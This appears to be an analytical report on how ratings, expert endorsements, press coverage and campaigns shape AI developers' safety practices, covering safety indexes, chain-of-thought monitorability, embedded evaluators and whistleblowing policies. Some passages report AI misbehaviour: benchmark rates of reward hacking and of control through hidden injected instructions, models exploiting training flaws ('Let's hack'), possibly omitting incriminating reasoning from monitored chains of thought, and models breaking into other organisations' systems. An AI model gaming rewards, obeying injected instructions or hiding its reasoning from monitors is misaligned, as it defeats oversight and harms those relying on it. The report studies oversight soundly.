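For that edition the institute used public sources and a company survey to collect evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where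 an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, and averaged them.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

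Letter grades make some small differences look large. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ although a B− is worth 2.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and the domains counted equally, one reviewer who raised OpenAI by a full letter in one domain would have added about 0.024 to its score, roughly enough to keep it at a C+. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be useful to readers. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's opinion.

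Ranking first can be good publicity even when the grade is mediocre. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP report, mentioned Anthropic's top score in its summary before it mentioned the industry's failure to deal with "existential" threats. A company that mainly wants this kind of coverage only has to do better than its rivals, even if every company is far below the standard that the reviewers think necessary.

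#### How the grades have moved

In Chatterji and Toffel's study, the companies with the worst ratings improved most. But of the five AI companies that received a D or D− in winter 2025, only Meta had improved by the following summer, rising from sixth place to fourth. Alibaba Cloud kept its D−, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI all fell, with xAI dropping from fourth place to seventh.

The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Meta may have been responding to its poor grade, but approaching legal deadlines explain the fuller framework at least as well. Seven months is also a short time to build a testing team. The results so far therefore show no sign that a low grade by itself produces improvement, but they don't rule out a slower response, or that the companies would have done even less without the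 index.

The institute lists ways in each edition for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", which makes sense if companies respond most where improvement is easy. The effort required varies widely. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai could publish a safety framework within months. OpenAI would have to end its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic would have to restore the pause commitment it weakened. The institute could test its assumption in future editions by checking whether companies adopt the easier recommendations and ignore the rest.

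#### Who answers the raters

Companies can also respond to ratings by cooperating with the rater or refusing to. Cumming described the participation of five companies in the winter 2025 survey as a first, but did not name them or give totals for earlier editions. This suggests that cooperation is growing, but without the earlier totals the trend can't be measured. The summer 2026 scorecard has a row for survey responses, so a company's failure to respond appears beside its grades.

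Cooperation with the Transparency Index fell between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies it contacted prepared reports (74%). In 2025, only 7 of 23 agreed to (30%). One company that declined said its team was too busy, another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and a third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. The third reason is odd because the companies in the top three places all sell to other businesses.

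The researchers scored six of the companies that had submitted no report and left out the other ten. A company that expects a poor score might therefore do better to submit nothing and hope to be left out. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere all declined and received no score in 2025. The Future of Life Institute grades the companies it selects whether or not they cooperate, so they cannot avoid a grade by declining.

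The Future of Life Institute published its winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025. In early December 2026, its home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects and showed no winter 2026 edition.

### Objections to the Safety Index

#### The rater is also a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI, and bad grades for the whole industry support its case. In the institute's announcement of the winter 2025 grades, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in February 2026.

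The institute replies that independent experts assign the grades. This helps, but the institute chooses the experts, companies, indicators and evidence. One of the seven reviewers in 2026, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

A campaigner for regulation has a reason to grade every company harshly, but much less reason to favor OpenAI over Meta. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the grades themselves. Academic raters have outside ties as well. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the Transparency Index, helped write the European Union's code of practice, and his colleague Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. The researchers disclosed both ties and said they had finalized the scores before Klyman moved.

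#### Reviewers use their own judgement

Reviewers may weigh the same evidence differently, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven gave a company a C or some gave it a B and others a D. The Transparency Index is easier to check because its researchers publish the reason for each point and how often the scorers agreed.

Judgement also has advantages, because a reviewer can see when a long framework commits the company to nothing, even if that framework may still earn the point on a yes-or-no indicator. The institute could keep this advantage and still publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers.

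#### The method may not suit open models

Mistral, which came last, is known for releasing model weights. Developers that release weights can object that they cannot follow every safety practice of a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

The objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral received an F in five of the six domains, including safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish a framework, test a model before release and protect whistleblowers whether or not it releases the weights. Meta and Alibaba Cloud have also released weights, and both scored higher than Mistral.

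The Transparency Index offers a further check, because openness is an advantage there. The five developers it scored for open-weight models averaged higher than the eight it scored for closed ones. Mistral still received only 18 points for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model.

#### Disclosure is easier to score than safety

Ten of the Safety Index's 37 indicators cover information sharing, more than any other domain. Information sharing was also the best or joint-best domain for six of the nine companies, while existential safety was the worst or joint-worst for all nine. Information sharing is easier to improve because a company can publish a document within a month, while nobody knows how to prove that a far more capable system would remain under control.

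A developer that wants a better grade therefore has good reason to start by producing documents. These can be useful, because outsiders can criticise a published test method and staff can hold managers to a written rule. But if a score rose mostly because of information sharing, the rise would be weak evidence that risk had fallen, so it is better to track each domain's score than to rely on the overall grade.

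### How far the raters agree

If two raters use different methods and still rank companies in a similar order, the order probably reflects more than the preferences of a single rater. The winter 2025 Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index appeared within days of each other and had seven companies in common. The table ranks those seven on each index.

| Company | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 (score) |
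|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 (35) |
| Google | 3 | 2 (41) |
| xAI | 4 | 7 (14) |
| Meta | 5 or 6 | 5 (31) |
| DeepSeek | 5 or 6 | 4 (32) |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 (26) |

Meta ranked sixth of the eight companies in the winter Safety Index. DeepSeek received the same letter grade and ranked just above or below Meta, so the following calculation covers both cases.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The formula is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With DeepSeek ranked below Meta, D is 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/336, or 0.71. With DeepSeek ranked above Meta, D is 14 and the correlation is 0.75.

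This is fairly strong agreement, but with only seven companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Most of the disagreement concerns xAI, which was fourth on safety and last on transparency. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.89 or 0.94. The following summer, the Safety Index reviewers gave xAI an F, which brought them closer to the transparency researchers' view. Using the summer 2026 grades instead of the winter ones adds Mistral to the comparison and gives a correlation of 0.79 among eight companies, just above the roughly 0.74 required for that many companies. However, the two sets of results are then seven months apart.

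These raters both rely heavily on published documents and on what companies choose to tell them, so a secretive company with careful engineers would get low ratings from both. Their agreement therefore only partly confirms that either is right about safety.

### Ratings of risk management and ratings of models

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, focusing on the commitments in their safety frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings were even harsher than the Safety Index. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than weak. A company can use such a narrow rating to see exactly which clause to improve, but it could also raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its daily work.

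AI Lab Watch, a website created by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. Nobody has maintained it since September 2025. This is a practical weakness of small rating projects, because a company gains nothing from improving on a rating that is no longer updated. Larger projects also take a lot of work to keep up, and the 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year.

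Other raters examine models instead of companies, so they don't depend on documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects. The score combines both rates because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

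The index draws on five sets of tests, one of which checks whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. At launch it covered only harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services, but ran open-weight models itself without any added safety filters, as a determined criminal might. An open model's score may therefore understate the safety of a product that a careful business builds on it.

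iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes another rating of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan. It covers 17 benchmarks, and its results show how much a verdict can depend on the hazard. One benchmark measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another measured how often attackers could control a model with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. On that one a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. A single safety grade for Google would conceal both findings.

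Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". Developers may well react faster to model ratings than to company ratings, because engineers can retrain a model against a known weakness and see the score change within weeks. They can also train it to recognise the test. Four of the five sets in the Artificial Analysis index are public, so developers can train models on them, and a better score might reflect familiarity with the questions. Raters can reduce this problem by keeping some tests private and replacing them regularly.

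Testing a finished model also does not show who can stop its release, what protects an employee who reports a problem, or how the company uses more capable models it has not released. Raters still depend on documents, surveys and people inside the companies for that information.

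## How expert endorsement works and when it fails

A rater has to assess every company on its list, while an expert can endorse one practice or company and ignore the rest. An endorsement can influence a developer in three ways.

Expert endorsement can give developers information, because experts may know whether a practice works. A company that has never run a dangerous-capability test can avoid mistakes by following the advice of people who have, and that advice would help even if nobody else heard it.

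Expert endorsement can act as certification for people who cannot judge a company's safety work themselves. They may trust the company because someone they respect vouches for it. The company gains from that trust whether or not the expert looked closely. METR's staff once had to correct the belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it found anything alarming.

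Expert endorsement can also influence a developer through its staff. Its researchers often know the outside experts personally and want their good opinion. If a respected scientist supports a practice, an employee can propose it without seeming eccentric, and a manager who refuses has to give a reason. DiMaggio and Powell called this kind of influence normative pressure.

### Biotechnology firms with prominent partners

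Evidence for certification comes from biotechnology, where outsiders also struggle to judge quality. *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) examines a large sample of young, venture-backed biotechnology firms. Investors could learn little from such a firm's short record and early science. The researchers proposed that investors would therefore judge the firm by how prominent its partners and shareholders were.

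Stuart and colleagues looked at how quickly young firms went public and at their market value when they did. Firms with prominent organisations as alliance partners and shareholders went public sooner and at higher values. A large partner can also bring money and skills, but the researchers concluded that much of the benefit came from the status young firms gained by association.

A prominent drug company may also be good at picking promising start-ups, in which case investors who followed its choice were relying on its knowledge as well as its reputation. Both outcomes depended on what investors believed, so neither measured whether the firms' drugs worked.

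OpenAI and Google are much better known than a young biotechnology firm, so a famous supporter adds little to their general standing. But outsiders can hardly judge the safety of their unreleased models, and certification should matter most when outsiders are this uncertain. A developer therefore has a reason to want to be publicly associated with METR even if it has no interest in METR's findings.

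### A paper on readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour and consider how their decisions might make it harder to read.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can work because of how nearly all leading models are built. When a task needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last, these models have to use the written text as working memory. They therefore cannot hide all of their reasoning on hard tasks, although they might still leave out the incriminating part. Models exploiting flaws in their training have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack".

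Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for understanding how it reaches its decisions. If a developer rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If the developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning that no longer reflects how it decides. Some experimental models reason in internal numbers and may not need words at all.

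Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

- develop tests of how well people and automated monitors can follow a model's reasoning
- publish the results in system cards
- consider the results when they train and release models, for example by going back to an earlier version if the reasoning became less readable during training

They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because developers might then feel pressure to train it to look safe.

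Twenty-five of the paper's 41 authors worked for AI developers, according to their listed affiliations. Google DeepMind employed 11 of them, OpenAI six and Anthropic five, while Meta, Amazon and Magic employed one each. The paper also named four "expert endorsers", three of them listed under AI companies: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The fourth, Geoffrey Hinton, was listed under the University of Toronto.

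Within months, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two inexpensive measures, legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Anyone can estimate both by giving a published prompt to a capable language model.

Some developers also let outsiders read their models' reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to have Apollo Research, an evaluation group that began as a non-profit, test whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its safeguards.

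These steps mostly meet the request for better tests. None of them shows a developer giving up a more capable model to keep a readable one, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

Developers also had their own reasons to keep models' reasoning readable, since it helps engineers find faulty tests and catch models that cheat. Korbak and colleagues cited several such uses that predated their paper. The paper may therefore have publicised an agreement that already existed inside the companies, as the 2023 expert survey partly did. It could still have made it harder for companies to quietly abandon readable reasoning, because employees could point to a public recommendation bearing senior colleagues' names.

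### Two letters about slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

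The 2023 request specified a length of time and a model to measure against, but a company that complied alone would have fallen behind its rivals.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

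Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reported that the statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

"Pacing the Frontier" called for government action, so the companies could endorse it without changing anything they did. Their endorsement is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than a new practice would be. The statement did address the fear of stopping alone, which had made a pause so unattractive in 2023.

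OpenAI did devote more effort to safety that summer. *Research acceleration*, a later OpenAI report on its use of AI in research, records a 77% rise in working weeks on safety and alignment between January and September. It says growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident in July. The incident and the statement came within weeks of each other, but OpenAI's account links the faster growth to the incident.

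Amodei then titled his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The employees' statement may have given him a phrase and a sign of support across the industry. But in the essay he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, which the employees had not requested.

The number of signatures does not explain why the two letters were received differently. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed another Future of Life Institute letter, which called for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but by mid-2026 no leading developer had committed to being the first to stop.

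### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works at a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Outside testing is older than this arrangement. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and METR ran its exercise at four developers in February and March 2026. Besides testing models, an embedded evaluator can study how a company trains them and uses them internally.

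On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's new commitment to embedded evaluators, and promised them "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and no other significant business with the developer. They also asked each developer to use several organisations with different expertise, be open about the terms and give evaluators the same access as its own highly privileged staff.

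On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wants safety assessors to examine and seven principles it wants them to follow, including giving a company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

#### Who is in place

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report.

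Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish its review of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. That relationship is hard to reconcile with the experts' condition on other business.

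On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week on-site pilot, in which it will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

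The table compares the experts' conditions with the terms for two of the teams. The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | Experts' letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged staff | Roughly equal to that of risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
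| What the company can withhold | Sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it cannot provide for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Time-limited redactions for a few critical interests | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |

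OpenAI's programme disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Boise State Public Radio reported both views in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

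In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He also quoted a useful safeguard in Apollo's terms. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers will at least know there is a gap.

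Access to a company does not guarantee a reliable verdict. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Musk also posted in September about embedding evaluators, and the experts' letter cited their posts as encouraging. As of late November, however, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been the only developers to name embedded evaluators. Anthropic had started giving METR access, while OpenAI had announced narrower pilots.

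#### What else could explain the change

Both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord that developers had signed in September and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement. The lawsuit could not have prompted the programme, because Reuters had already described OpenAI's negotiations with outside reviewers in October.

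Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also been discussing an industry body to test models before release. A July essay by Hassabis prompted those talks, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The companies were therefore already moving towards outside testing, although an industry body that tests finished models is quite different from outsiders working inside a company.

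### Independent experts and a rival's chief executive

The experts' letter cannot have prompted the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, because it came after them. Altman was responding to Amodei. When a rival's chief executive supports a practice and adopts it, competitors risk looking careless if they refuse, and they know at least one other company will take on the same burden. OpenAI's response was therefore partly imitation of a rival, although Amodei's essay was also an endorsement.

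Amodei had commercial reasons to support embedded evaluation. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the practice was probably a smaller step for Anthropic than for a company without that history. If customers or governments came to expect it, Anthropic would have an early advantage. But Amodei also committed his own company to scrutiny, which is a far greater burden than signing a letter about someone else's.

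Independent experts had a better chance of influencing the terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open, and its final terms with METR resemble the letter's conditions on redactions.

But METR was itself bargaining for similar terms and published its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. The letter may have strengthened METR's position, or Anthropic may have conceded because it needed a credible evaluator. OpenAI faced the same public conditions and offered much less access.

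### Disagreement and self-interest

A developer that dislikes a practice can often find a respected expert who agrees. Within weeks of the 2023 pause letter, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, publicly argued against a pause.

Experts can also disagree about details. Korbak and colleagues thought that some training aimed directly at a model's reasoning might make the model safer, even if it made the text a less faithful record. A firm promise never to train on the reasoning would rule out such training. That may be why they asked developers to "consider" readability rather than protect it in every case.

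An endorsement is more informative when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. The signatories of the embedded-evaluation letter include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for warning of very rapid and dangerous progress. A shared view of the risk is unlikely to explain why they both signed.

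Experts who work for developers know things that outsiders do not, such as which tests fail in practice. They also have reasons to prefer measures that their employers can manage. The chain-of-thought paper left each developer to weigh readability against other goals. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" might want a government to be able to slow the whole industry, which would make their employers less likely to fall behind competitors.

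Independent experts can also have a stake in what they endorse. The head of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio signed the embedded-evaluation letter in a personal capacity, and all three organisations have since made agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. Evaluators are well placed to say what access they need, but they also gain work and standing when developers have to provide it.

Certification is least trustworthy when a company chooses who will vouch for it. OpenAI selected all four of its assessors. It had reportedly considered buying one, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's research may still be excellent, but outsiders can learn less about OpenAI's safety from Goodfire's involvement than from an unfavourable report by an evaluator OpenAI did not choose.

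### Do developers follow requests that are specific, cheap and popular with staff?

One hypothesis is that endorsement leads developers to adopt a practice when it is specific, places little burden on them and has the support of their own staff. The table applies this hypothesis to the requests discussed here. The chain-of-thought paper has two entries because its requests differ so much in the burden they place on developers.

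| Request | Specific | Cheap for developers | Staff support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Yes | No | Limited | No leading developer paused |
| Tests of readable reasoning (2025) | Fairly | Yes | Strong | New measures and some outside testing |
| Readability as a factor in training and release (2025) | No | Not always | Strong | No clear example |
| Government tools for pacing AI (2026) | No | Yes | Strong | Endorsement by two companies |
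| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Yes, after the experts' letter | No | Unclear | Broad access at Anthropic, narrower pilots at OpenAI |

The pause letter shows that a specific request is not enough. The chain-of-thought paper fits the hypothesis well, because the clearest progress came on the request that was easiest to meet. "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that staff support can win a company's endorsement even when the request is vague, at least if the company doesn't have to do anything.

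Embedded evaluators take up staff time, may see trade secrets and can publish embarrassing findings, yet two developers announced arrangements for them within about two months of their pledges. A rival's commitment and a series of incidents may have made refusing harmful too. The drawbacks seem to have affected the terms more than the decision to announce an arrangement, since the companies negotiated hardest over secrets and publication.

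Five requests are too few to show which condition matters most. Staff are also more likely to support a practice they already find useful, and such a practice will usually be easy to extend. Ease and staff support therefore tend to occur together, and either could explain why a developer acted.

System cards offer a better test. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in them once credible tests existed. The request is specific, takes fairly little work and is popular with senior staff at several companies. A researcher could check every system card published since October 2025 for these results, and compare developers whose employees wrote or endorsed the paper with those, such as Mistral and Alibaba Cloud, that had no employees among its authors or endorsers. If the first group reports the results no more often than the second, staff support probably matters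 less than the hypothesis assumes.

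## Whistleblowing policies: press, ratings and experts acting together

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. By June 2026, none of the other seven companies that the Future of Life Institute grades had followed them. Journalists, raters and experts all took an interest in these policies, and most of their actions have known dates, so we can check who acted before each change.

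### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI later removed the requirement, according to The Information.

Press coverage is the most likely reason for the reversal. The agreements existed before May, but that was when outsiders, and probably many current employees, learned about them. People could object to a company threatening to take back earned pay without understanding AI. As in the Russian study of corporate governance, the coverage concerned a norm that almost everyone accepted.

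In July, the Washington Post reported on a letter from whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators, and made them give up their right to whistleblower compensation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In a statement carried by WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

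Outsiders could not check the first part of that reply until October, when OpenAI released its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The press reports probably contributed to the release, but the letter to the SEC may have too, since a public policy that affirms the right to approach regulators is useful to a company facing a possible investigation. Current and former AI employees had also called for stronger whistleblower rights in the "Right to Warn" letter that June.

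The coverage cannot explain why OpenAI had a reporting channel, because the company's anonymous Integrity Line dates to April 2024, a month before the first reports, according to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The scandal better explains why OpenAI made its rules public.

### A rating and a campaign in the same month

In July 2025 the AI Safety Index criticised other companies for not publishing their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had surveyed companies for the index, asking whether their policies were public and, if not, why. xAI answered that its policy was private because it only applied to xAI employees. Most internal policies apply only to a company's own employees, and OpenAI had still published its policy.

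On 30 July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, launched the "Publish Your Policies" campaign. Its backers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaign had more than 30 supporters at launch and more than 35 by December.

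The rating and the campaign were closely connected, so a company that felt pressure from both was partly hearing from the same people. AIWI cited the new index in its press release to support its demand, and later compared OpenAI's policy with the company's answers to the index's survey. Russell later graded companies for the 2026 index.

One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually threatens legal action. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, described the letter in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company later changed its position. The letter suggests that even a request that is easy to meet can provoke resistance.

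### Anthropic's partial policy and California's SB 53

The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) still listed Anthropic's whistleblowing policy as non-public. Anthropic published a policy the following month, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its rules on other misconduct internal, as AIWI notes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

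AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". Scandal does not seem to have driven the decision, since no public row over whistleblowing at Anthropic preceded it. But it is harder to accept that there was no regulatory pressure, because California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier.

#### What the law requires

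According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), California already had a general whistleblower law that protects employees who report legal violations to a government agency or inside the company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing. But an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law, so the law may not protect employees who report such dangers.

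SB 53 addresses part of that gap. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. The protections took effect in 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk.

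SB 53 covers fewer employees than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before, and sets a stricter threshold for the disclosures it protects. Anthropic had criticised the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047 even while backing the bill, but it openly supported SB 53, so it did not have to be forced to accept the law.

#### Whether the law explains the decision

Anthropic's policy overlaps with the channel that SB 53 requires. The act makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks, so violating the Responsible Scaling Policy could also violate state law. The act's whistleblower protections were about to take effect, so Anthropic had good reason to have its reporting rules ready by the end of 2025.

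But SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not require a company to publish its policy. For example, Meta said in its survey response for the 2026 index that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the act's wording. The law very probably shaped that procedure, but Meta's main whistleblowing policy remained private.

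European rules come closer to recommending publication. The EU's code of practice suggests that companies make their whistleblower policy readily available to workers, such as on their website, but only as an example of good practice. Neither Mistral nor xAI had published a policy by June 2026, although Mistral had signed the code and xAI had agreed to sign its safety chapter.

The campaign and the index are therefore better explanations than the law for Anthropic's decision to publish. The people behind both had asked for publication, and an early version of AIWI's comparison table credited only OpenAI with a public policy. That was awkward for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more careful of the two. However, neither AIWI nor Transformer quotes Anthropic on its reasons, so this is an inference from timing and content.

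When AIWI described the decision as free of pressure, it also left out its own campaign. Koch had reason to be generous, because he wanted other companies to expect praise for publishing.

### OpenAI's longer policy

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one. The Information suggested this could pressure other companies to follow. AIWI had already sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the old policy, and *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. For example, OpenAI gave its compliance team the central role in handling reports. AIWI had objected to the legal team controlling the process because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company.

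OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the critique, and AIWI's recommendations drew on international standards that OpenAI could have consulted directly. The revision may therefore not reflect expert influence, even though it appears to. But the two sides discussed the findings, so AIWI may still have influenced the final text. Comparing that text with a draft from before the critique would show how much.

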